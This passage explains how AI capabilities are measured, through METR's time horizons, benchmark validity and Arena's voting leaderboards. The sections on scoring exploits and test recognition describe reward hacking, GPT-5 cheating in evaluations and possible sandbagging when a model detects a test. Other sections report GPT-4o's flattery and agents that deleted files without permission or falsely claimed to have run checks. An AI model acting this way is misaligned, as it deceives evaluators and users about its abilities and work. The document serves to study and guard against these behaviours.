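3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time.

The curve is logistic. If t is the human time for a task, the predicted chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

At t = h the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 1, the agent should solve 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. With a slope of 2, it should solve 94% of the one-hour tasks. Task lengths are human working times, and the agent may finish much faster.

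A horizon is easier to interpret than a percentage and in principle has no upper limit, but estimating it well requires enough tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original figures took people eight hours or less. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

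Near the limit of the task set, details of the method start to affect the estimated horizon. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, which put the 50% point at a longer task length. Leaving out the public tasks reduced the horizon to about 7 hours, almost entirely because this removed a handful of AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

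The human times are also uncertain. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates, because a task is more likely to be among the longest if its time was overestimated. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

### What METR found in November 2026

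METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing roughly tenfold per year. Public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people tested.

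The rate of doubling is more reliable than any one horizon. If every human time were twice as long as recorded, every horizon would double too, but the time between doublings would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with allowance for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current rate, horizons grow by that factor in a little over four months.

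Changing the tasks can have a larger effect. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR revised its task set in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied yearly growth from about tenfold to seventeenfold. METR attributed the change to new tasks with a slightly different spread of difficulty. A horizon of 27 hours on the newest tasks is therefore not directly comparable with 12 hours on the older ones.

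Equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty for a model either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then rose almost steadily. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for models than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

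Measurement is getting harder partly because long tasks are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1 million. If models' horizons double every 3.6 months, they would grow from 16 to 32 hours in less time than it might take to prepare such a set.

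The other difficulty is that many long tasks have no answer that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks in METR's update that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but a horizon based on checkable tasks does not measure how much they have improved on the others.

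### Whether the test measures the ability

Construct validity comes from psychology, where researchers cannot directly observe qualities such as personality and so need evidence that a test measures them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two classic checks to AI benchmarks. Results from tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree less with results from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If two mathematics benchmarks and a reading benchmark all rank models the same way, the agreement may reflect general ability and reveals little about mathematics.

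Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how benchmark creators deal with validity. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for the words "benchmark" and "language model" or "LLM", and found 2,189 matches. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445. For each paper, they recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, what the tasks were, how answers were scored and what its creators concluded.

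About 22% of the papers did not define the ability they were testing. Of those that did, 48% used a definition that other researchers would dispute, as is common with "harmlessness", so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

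These percentages are approximate, since two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately well. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. Its eight recommendations apply to those too:

- Define the ability precisely, and measure its parts separately.
- Keep other skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score.
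- Choose items that represent the whole range of tasks.
- If the items come from an older test, report that test's limitations.
- Check for contamination and keep some items secret.
- Report uncertainty and use statistical tests to compare models.
- Analyse the errors that models make.
- Explain why the tasks and the scoring rule are evidence of the ability.

The third recommendation matters for exams borrowed from people. AIME does not allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score may therefore not predict how it handles larger numbers. They judge GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but less clearly valid as a test of "logical reasoning", which its creators also mention.

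Harder tests do not necessarily have better construct validity. Results on TheoPhysEval are good evidence that agents can carry out well-defined calculations, because its problems require them. Chandra and colleagues stress that physicists must also find worthwhile questions and turn them into calculations. In their experience, agents are still poor at choosing interesting problems and at changing direction when a problem proves too hard, although they have not measured this.

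*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* cites METR's finding that a software project's maintainers would reject many of the repairs that pass SWE-bench's tests. A repair can pass the tests and still be badly written or break the project's conventions.

Companies' records of their own work also show lower success than the benchmarks suggest. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that, of the research tasks given to its agents in October that would take a person two to four hours, the agents had completed an estimated 46% unaided. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such records with time horizons at an 80% success rate, projected from benchmark scores. The projected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

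Those ratios are rough, because the projections convert scores on Epoch AI's general index into time horizons and the companies estimate human time in their own ways. Staff also decide which tasks to give an agent, and may keep the easy or the hard ones for themselves. But the gap is too large to dismiss, and it fits METR's results, since work inside a company involves more judgement and fewer automatic checks. Benchmarks built from professional work, such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, are meant to measure performance on such work more directly.

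### Agents that exploit the scoring rule

Stronger agents are better at finding ways to score well without doing the task. If a benchmark rewards a program for running fast, an agent might tamper with the timer instead of improving the program. If it rewards passing a set of tests, the agent might write code that recognises those tests and returns the expected outputs. Researchers call this reward hacking. Weak agents rarely manage it, so a flaw in the scoring rule may have little effect for years and then inflate the scores of the newest models.

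According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating in METR's tests. An evaluator who finds cheating has to decide how to score it. Marking it as a failure may understate what the model can do, because the model might have solved the task honestly if cheating had been impossible. Marking it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. If an agent honestly solves 60 of 100 tasks and cheats on 10 more, the two rules give scores of 60% and 70%, so readers need to know which rule the evaluator used for each model.

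Reading the transcripts is the main defence, but an agent working for hours produces far more text than people can check. METR has published MALT, a collection of agent transcripts that people have reviewed and labelled for behaviour that threatens evaluations. Researchers can use it to test whether an automatic monitor catches such behaviour. A monitor will still miss some cases, and if it catches one model's cheating more often than another's, the difference will affect which model scores higher.

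### Models that recognise a test

A model may also detect that it is being tested. Benchmarks are often recognisable by their tidy files, invented names, single correct answers and lack of a real user. Models sometimes mention this in their reasoning. OpenAI found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, than it had before.

Recognising a test changes a model's score only if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being watched. On a safety test, it might refuse a harmful request that it would carry out in ordinary use, which makes it look safer than it is. On a test of dangerous abilities, it might deliberately do badly (researchers call this sandbagging) and so look less capable than it is.

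METR had an AI review GPT-5's reasoning for signs of sandbagging and concluded that sandbagging was unlikely. That method works only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reaches its decisions. More realistic tasks are harder for models to recognise as tests, but they are also harder to score automatically. Two models that both recognise a benchmark as a test may get equal scores on it and still behave differently outside it.

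## How public voting ranks models

Real requests rarely come with an answer key, but the person who wrote the request can usually say which of two answers is better. On the voting site Arena, people enter their own prompts and vote for the answer they prefer, and the site turns these votes into a ranking of models.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say in *Chatbot Arena* that they built the site because fixed benchmarks leave little room for open-ended requests, their questions leak into training data over time, and many complex tasks have no single right answer. Arena's visitors bring new prompts every day. They compare answers instead of scoring them because thousands of strangers would not apply a marking scheme in the same way. Their votes also show developers which answers people like, which an exam score does not, although people can like an answer that is wrong.

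Researchers at Berkeley and several other universities launched the site as Chatbot Arena on 24 April 2023. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, with 77% of the conversations in English. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a total of over 3 million votes, and *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports more than 10 million by June 2026. The project became a company called LMArena in 2025, shortened its name to Arena in January 2026, and now also sells evaluations to developers.

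Other researchers have copied the idea for specialised work. *DSArena* (2026), which compares complete data analyses, describes two predecessors, Copilot Arena for code completions and SciArena for questions about the scientific literature.

### From one vote to a rating

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their replies side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can ask follow-up questions before picking the better answer, declaring a tie or rejecting both. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation cannot sway the voter. In the early data, conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes were based on a single reply from each model.

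Arena does not count every vote. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes filters introduced in July 2025. One removes conversations in which the visitor tries to find out which model is answering. These account for less than 4% of votes. Another limits how often the same common prompt can count and removes about 10%.

Arena then fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor one rating. If model A's rating is d points above model B's, then

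probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

This is the same logistic curve that Ho and colleagues used for benchmark scores, with an opponent in place of the benchmark. The 400 only sets the size of a point. Adding the same number to every rating doesn't change any prediction, so a rating has no meaning by itself.

| Rating gap | Expected share of wins | Votes between the two models needed to rule out a tie |
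|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% | about 116,000 |
| 15 | 52.2% | about 2,100 |
| 100 | 64.0% | about 45 |

The last column shows the number of votes needed for a 95% interval around the expected share to exclude 50%. Small gaps take a very large number of votes to confirm and make little difference to a user.

Suppose model A wins 64 of 100 votes against model B, B wins 64 of 100 against model C, and A wins 70 of 100 against C. Each of the first two results implies a 100-point gap in ratings. A would then be 200 points above C and should win 76% of their votes, not 70%, so no set of ratings matches all three results. The fitted ratings are the ones that make the whole set of votes most probable. A is then 83 points above B, and B is 83 points above C, which predicts 62% for the first two pairings and 72% for the third. With these ratings, each model's predicted total of wins equals its actual total,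 which is 134 out of 200 for A.

Arena at first used Elo ratings, which come from chess and change after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K scales each rating change. If two models start at 1500, K is 32 and A wins the first vote, A moves to 1516 and B to 1484. If B wins the next vote, it gains about 17.5 points and finishes 3 points ahead, although each model has won once. A would finish ahead if the same two votes came in the opposite order.

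Giving recent games more influence makes sense for chess players, whose ability changes over time, but not for a model with fixed weights. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, announced the switch to Bradley-Terry, which many other voting sites also use. TTS Arena's *Ranking*, the documentation of a site for speech generators, points out that the order of the votes does not affect the results under Bradley-Terry.

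### Reading the leaderboard

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by a Chinese technology site, gives Arena's text ratings for the week ending 6 September. These are some of the top ten:

| Rank | Model | Rating | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 1507 ± 5 | 27,189 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.6, high effort | 1505 ± 4 | 72,099 |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort | 1504 ± 11 | 2,906 |
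| 8 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 1494 ± 9 | 5,125 |
| 9 | Claude Opus 5, high effort | 1493 ± 5 | 35,174 |
| 10 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 1492 ± 5 | 24,064 |

The top two models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, are effectively tied. If their errors are independent, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about −4 to 8 points, so Fable 5 would win between 49% and 51% of votes against Opus 4.6. An undated table on Arena's own site lists them one point apart, at 1506 and 1505. The tenth-placed model should still win nearly 48% of votes against the leader. Newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, joined the text board later in September.

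Arena also publishes a range of ranks for each model. It calculates the best possible rank by assuming that the model's true rating is at the top of its interval and every other model's is at the bottom, and the worst by assuming the reverse. Until November 2025, LMArena showed only the best possible rank, which favoured new models with few votes. In the September table, that rule would have put Gemini 3.8 Flash joint first, because no other model's interval is entirely above its own. Opus 5, with almost the same rating but seven times as many votes, would have been third.

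### How often each pair meets

Arena shows some pairs of models more often than others. Chiang and colleagues designed a rule that favours pairs for which another vote would reduce the uncertainty most. When they simulated it, estimating the win rates between pairs to a set precision took 4,400 votes instead of 6,800. For the ratings, the reduction was much smaller, from 17,200 votes to 16,400. Arena has since also shown the strongest models more often to give visitors better answers, according to LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

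Uneven pairing can shift the ratings as well as affect their precision, because the Bradley-Terry model does not describe voters perfectly. If A and C in the example above had met ten times as often, with A still winning 70%, A's lead over B would fall from 83 points to 75 without any change in the votes between A and B. Arena therefore gives less weight to each vote from a frequent pairing. This makes the ratings fairer to rarely shown models but widens the intervals.

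### Different boards for different users

A single rating also hides disagreement between groups of users. If programmers prefer A to B 90% of the time and an equal number of novelists prefer B to A 90% of the time, the two models get the same rating, which is wrong for both groups. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) argue that one global ranking can systematically misrepresent users, and look for rankings that account for such groups.

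The kind of request can affect the result as much as the user does. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using an AI judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53.3% on film recommendations. By the formula above, those results correspond to gaps of about 590 and 23 rating points. An overall rating therefore depends on what visitors ask.

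Arena publishes separate boards for coding, web development, search, images and other uses. In November 2025 it added eight boards for occupational fields and one for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of all prompts. In the September tables, Claude Fable 5 came first for text but eighth for web development, where it was 168 points behind GPT-6 Astra. That gap implies that Fable 5 would win about 28% of votes against Astra on web development. Ratings from different boards cannot be compared, and ratings are less precise on boards with fewer votes. Muse Spark 1.2's rating had a margin of error of 10 points on the text board, where it had 3,240 votes, and 20 points on the coding board, where it had 935.

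### Removing the effect of style

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long or neatly formatted. To correct for this, LMSYS (2024) added four features to the Bradley-Terry fit: the length of the answer and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. In effect, the formula becomes

probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(d + s)/400))

where s is the advantage, in rating points, that A gets from the differences in style. The fit estimates s from all the votes, including those in which a model that usually writes at length happened to give the shorter answer.

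If model A wins 64% of votes against model B, its lead before style control is 100 points. If its longer answers typically add 60 points to its score, its lead after style control is 40 points, and it should win about 56% of votes between answers of similar style. If they add 120 points, A falls 20 points behind B after style control.

The regression can overcorrect, because it removes credit for length even when the extra text is useful. One set of style effects also may not suit every kind of request. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently, and it left those ratings uncorrected while it investigated.

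Arena now uses the same method to correct for other biases. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier. Arena added a term for each effect to the fit before counting the votes.

### Ranking agents without votes

Comparing two answers side by side is less practical when an agent works for an hour and produces a folder of files. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, therefore has no head-to-head votes. Arena assigns a model to each session at random and records what happens. The first version used five signals:

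- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints
- whether the user accepted the agent's attempt to correct a mistake
- how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command
- whether the agent tried to use a tool that did not exist

For each signal, a model's score was its average result minus the average across all models. If three models succeeded on 70%, 60% and 50% of tasks, their scores would be +10, 0 and −10. The headline figure was the average of a model's five signal scores. Random assignment gives this method an advantage over companies' records of their own agents, because users cannot save their hardest tasks for a favourite model.

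Under Arena's original rule for scoring corrections, an agent that made ten mistakes and fixed nine scored better than one that made one mistake and did not fix it. An agent that made no mistakes got no credit. Arena changed this rule in September and a similar one for failed commands in October, and many models moved in the ranking as a result.

Arena revised the method again in November and now publishes its results as an index. Its *Coding Index* (2026), dated 22 November, covers more than a million sessions. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, but its median cost per task was $33.11, compared with $8.60 for Opus 5.5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked first on task completion alone. These points do not come from head-to-head votes, so the 107-point gap cannot be converted into a win rate.

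User reactions are a poor guide to whether an agent is honest. Someone who reads that all the tests passed may approve the work without knowing that the agent never ran them. In October 2026 Arena launched a separate Alignment Index, which measures unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026). It compared 27 models over 90,000 sessions. Arena (2026) reports that newer generations did better, with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the best, but that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not run.

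### Do votes agree with experts and benchmarks?

Chiang and colleagues tested the quality of votes by having graduate students at Berkeley judge a sample of the same comparisons. The students did not know which model had written which answer, and they spent three to five minutes on each comparison, checking facts online. They agreed with the voters 73% to 83% of the time, which the researchers regard as good evidence of the votes' quality.

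That range is less impressive than it looks because GPT-4 Turbo took part in every comparison and was much stronger than its opponents. Two people who usually prefer the stronger model will often agree, even if they disagree about which of its answers are poor. The last column below gives an estimate of the agreement expected by chance, based on how often each group chose GPT-4 Turbo, ignoring ties.

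| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Judges | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% |
| | Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% |
| | The two experts | 89.8% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Voters and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% |
| | Voters and expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% |
| | The two experts | 79.4% | 76% |

Voters clearly identified the better model, but the evidence that they could identify the better answer in a particular comparison is much weaker. They also saw a smaller difference between the models than experts did. GPT-4 Turbo won 81% of votes against Llama 2 13B, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 250 points, but it won 87% and 89% of the experts' verdicts, which corresponds to 330 to 370 points. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the extra disagreement to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors. In July 2026, Arena launched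 a leaderboard that considers factual accuracy as well as preference.

The top models are now much closer together than those in the 2024 test, and other measures can rank them differently. In September, Claude Opus 5 was 12 points behind the older Opus 4.6 on the text leaderboard, a gap too large to attribute to chance. But on agent tasks in August, Arena (2026) ranked Opus 5 above Opus 4.8, which is newer than Opus 4.6. A model can improve at agent work without its chat replies becoming more popular.

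Agent Arena's results do not always match automatically scored tests either. Opus 5.5 led one of the two coding tests in Artificial Analysis's index in October and was second on Agent Arena's Coding Index in November. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, which led the other test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, was only 24th on the Coding Index. Terminal-Bench checks whether an agent completes 66 set tasks, while the Coding Index also counts users' praise, complaints and corrections on work they chose themselves. A buyer who needs an agent to run commands unattended might reasonably give more weight to Terminal-Bench, and one whose staff will work alongside the agent might give more to the Coding Index.

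Arena's visitors may also differ from a buyer's staff. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers interested in language models. More votes from the same kind of visitor would make the ratings more precise, but no more representative of what nurses or accountants would prefer.

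## How voting leaderboards can mislead

Arena's margins of error show how far a rating might move if the same kinds of visitors voted again. They don't account for developers who publish only their best result, or for visitors who prefer a wrong answer because it looks good. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit from April 2025, is the most detailed criticism of the site. Eight of its thirteen authors worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on Arena, as the paper discloses. The audit used records of about two million comparisons between 243 models from 42 developers, including 5,800 comparisons that its authors collected from the live site to find models that developers were testing privately.

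### The best of several entries

Developers can test an unreleased model on Arena under a code name, get the result privately, and drop the model without its score being made public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found 27 private variants from Meta on the main board shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Meta had another 16 on the board for image tasks. The paper found none from university laboratories.

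A developer that tests several variants of a model and publishes only the best result will tend to get an inflated rating, even if the variants are equally good. Chance puts some ratings above the true value and some below it, and the developer keeps the highest. With ten variants, the chance that all ten ratings fall below the true value is 1 in 1,024. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of the ten is on average about 1.5 standard errors too high.

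The standard error of a model's rating shrinks as the model receives more votes. After n votes against equally strong opponents, with no ties, it is about 347/√n points, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. These standard errors give the following average inflation.

| Equally good variants | Highest rating, in standard errors above the truth | Inflation after 1,000 votes each | Inflation after 3,000 votes each |
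|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.5 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.2 | 25 points | 14 points |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports much larger gains from its simulations, about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated ratings arbitrarily. For 10 variants to produce a gain of 100 points, the ratings would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than chance produces after 1,000 votes. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table.

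LMArena is probably right about the size of the effect, but 11 points matters because only 15 points separated first place from tenth on the text board in September 2026.

The researchers also tried private testing themselves. They entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling LMArena that the copies were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena objected that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores did not really differ. That is true, but a developer could still have benefited from the 17-point gap, which was due to chance, by publishing only the higher score.

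Two different variants of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097, a wider gap than chance would usually produce. If the second variant really was better, its higher score reflected more than luck, and choosing it was reasonable. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But a developer that tests many candidates can overtake a rival that enters only one, even if the rival's models are better on average.

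The part of the gain due to luck shrinks as new votes arrive. If Arena combines 1,000 test votes that put a model 17 points too high with 2,000 new votes, the expected inflation falls to just under 6 points. If it counts only the new votes, the inflation disappears.

LMArena made similar changes to its rules. It first promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had 2,000 new votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy in force in April 2026, has no ten-model threshold. Any model that a developer tested anonymously keeps a "preliminary" label until it has enough new votes, but the policy doesn't specify a number.

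The researchers had also asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit each developer to a fixed number of variants at a time, such as three. Arena has done neither, and its policy still lets developers withdraw an unreleased model and test as many variants as the site can handle.

The two sides also disagree about whether private testing was secret. LMArena says its policy had been public since March 2024, and a post by LMSYS from that month mentions "preview testing" with both open-source and commercial developers. But LMArena promised in its reply to say explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests the earlier policy had not made this clear. LMArena also denies favouring large companies, saying it tested nine unreleased Cohere models in early 2025, including vision models, and fewer for OpenAI or xAI.

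### Unequal shares of votes and data

In early 2025, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of Arena's comparisons on its busiest day. The highest share for any model from Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%. LMArena attributes such gaps to its policy of showing the strongest models more often. The extra votes make a model's rating more precise but should not raise it, because Arena corrects for uneven pairing.

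The extra comparisons also give developers data. A developer that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to it, while one whose model runs on another company's servers can request only 20% of the data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. It puts the combined share of 83 open-weight models at 29.7%, and that of 41 fully open-source models, whose developers release more than just the weights, at 8.9%.

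LMArena put the true share of open models at 40.9% and complained that the audit had undercounted them. The audit's two figures for open models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the numbers but differ over whether "open source" should include models such as Llama.

Arena's data could help a developer because many prompts repeat. In a sample of 197,217 conversations, the researchers found that on average about 20% of a month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. To see how much such data might help, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on the same amount of data, varying only the share that came from Arena. An AI judge then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

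| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the model's win rate on Arena-Hard but did not improve its score on the exam questions in MMLU. LMArena objects that Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of prompts and no human votes, so the result does not show that a model's Arena rating would rise as much. Companies with popular chatbots also have their own users' conversations to train on and may gain less from Arena's. The experiment still shows that a developer can make a model much better at answering Arena-style prompts without making it better at exam questions. Whether that counts as gaming depends on how closely those prompts resemble what the developer's customers ask.

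Arena's choice of which models to retire can also affect the rankings. The researchers found that it had nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its public code listed only 47 as retired. Arena had retired about 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones. It has to retire some models because a site with hundreds of them cannot collect enough votes for all.

Retiring a model can distort the rankings if visitors' requests later change. In one simulation, model B beat model D 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% of the time on another. If D left before the second kind became common, B kept its early wins and avoided most of its later losses, so it ranked too high. The simulation had only four models, and the researchers chose their win rates, so it shows that the problem is possible but not how large it is on Arena. LMArena agreed to label retired models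 clearly, and Arena now keeps a public list of them.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and one of them, Maverick, appeared near the top of the leaderboard, ahead of GPT-4o. But Meta had customised the ranked version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", to appeal to human voters, and the version people could download was a different one.

LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge the answers for themselves, and added the public version of Maverick to the site. The experimental version had ranked second, and TechCrunch reported that the public one ranked 32nd.

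More votes would not have corrected this error, because visitors did prefer the experimental version. The rating misled readers because they took it to describe the model Meta had released. A buyer comparing Maverick's rating with another model's would therefore have learned little about the version on offer.

Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer that wants a launch score for a model available early on Arena must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two turn out to differ. The April 2026 version let developers choose a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that can change a model's tone and format. The current version doesn't mention this option.

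### What wins votes

Customising a model for voters can make its answers more appealing without making them more accurate. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations itself, claims that the easiest way to climb the leaderboard is to write longer answers with bold headings, bullet points and emojis. When asked for the time, the experimental Maverick gave a decorated list of options instead of a short answer. Surge AI also claims that voters will choose an impressive-looking answer over a correct one. The 2024 comparison with graduate students supports a milder claim, since voters sometimes missed factual errors but still favoured the stronger model overall.

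Arena's style correction adjusts for length and formatting because software can count words and headings, but confidence is harder to measure. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compared ordinary raters' judgements with more careful checks of text that models had written more or less assertively. The raters noticed fewer factual errors when the writing was assertive. The models in that experiment are now obsolete, but the bias was in the raters, and voters who cannot check an answer still have to rely partly on how confident it sounds.

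People also tend to approve of answers that agree with or flatter them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users too much. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Small trials with users had looked positive before the launch, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

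Those ratings came from ChatGPT users, not Arena voters, but both roughly measure whether a user liked an answer on first reading. The episode shows that a model can do well on such a measure and still be bad enough for its developer to withdraw it within days.

More recent models still differ greatly in how readily they contradict a user. In March 2026, Arena reported on BullshitBench, a test made up of questions with nonsensical premises. Across more than 80 models, the rate of clear objections ranged from 2% to 91%. The test did not measure whether models lose votes by objecting. If they do, two models with equal ratings could differ a lot in how safe they are to rely on for advice.

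Arena's operators defend using preferences to develop models, and LMArena mentions a correction for sentiment as well as style. People have good reasons to prefer some answers, including clarity and a pleasant tone. A correction can separate these qualities from the rest of the rating, but it cannot establish whether a confident claim is true. That requires checking the facts, as Arena does for its factuality leaderboard.

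### How few votes decide first place

Even if every vote is honest, a handful of votes can determine which of two closely matched models comes first. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to search for the votes that most influence a ranking. In a public set of about 57,000 Arena votes, removing two changed which model came first. Changing the top model on MT-Bench, a smaller comparison with expert judges, required removing about 3% of the votes.

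A few votes can reverse the order of two closely rated models. If one model is 2 rating points ahead of another and they have met 10,000 times, the leader should have about 5,029 wins and the other model 4,971. Removing 59 of the leader's wins would put the other model ahead. Those 59 votes are 0.6% of the votes between the two models, but only 0.006% of the votes on a board with a million. Real ratings also depend on votes against other models, but a small number of votes can still reverse a close ranking.

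The study shows that first place means little when two models are nearly tied, which their margins of error already indicate. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader, so the result does not mean that Arena's ratings are generally unreliable. It does matter when deciding which votes to count. Arena's filter for repeated prompts removes about 10% of votes, thousands of times the share whose removal changed the leader in the study, so a reasonable change to such a filter could reorder nearly tied models.

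Dishonest votes are a more serious threat because they all push the ranking in the same direction. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) used past votes to simulate an attack and found that a few hundred dishonest votes could raise a model's ranking. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), co-written by members of the Arena team, put the number at around a thousand. Hiding the models' names gave little protection, because the researchers could tell which model had written a reply more than 95% of the time.

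Both studies simulated attacks, so they do not show that anyone has manipulated the public leaderboard. New models' ratings are the easiest to manipulate because they are based on fewer votes. A false vote moves the rating of a model with 2,900 votes about nine times as far as it moves the rating of one with 27,000.

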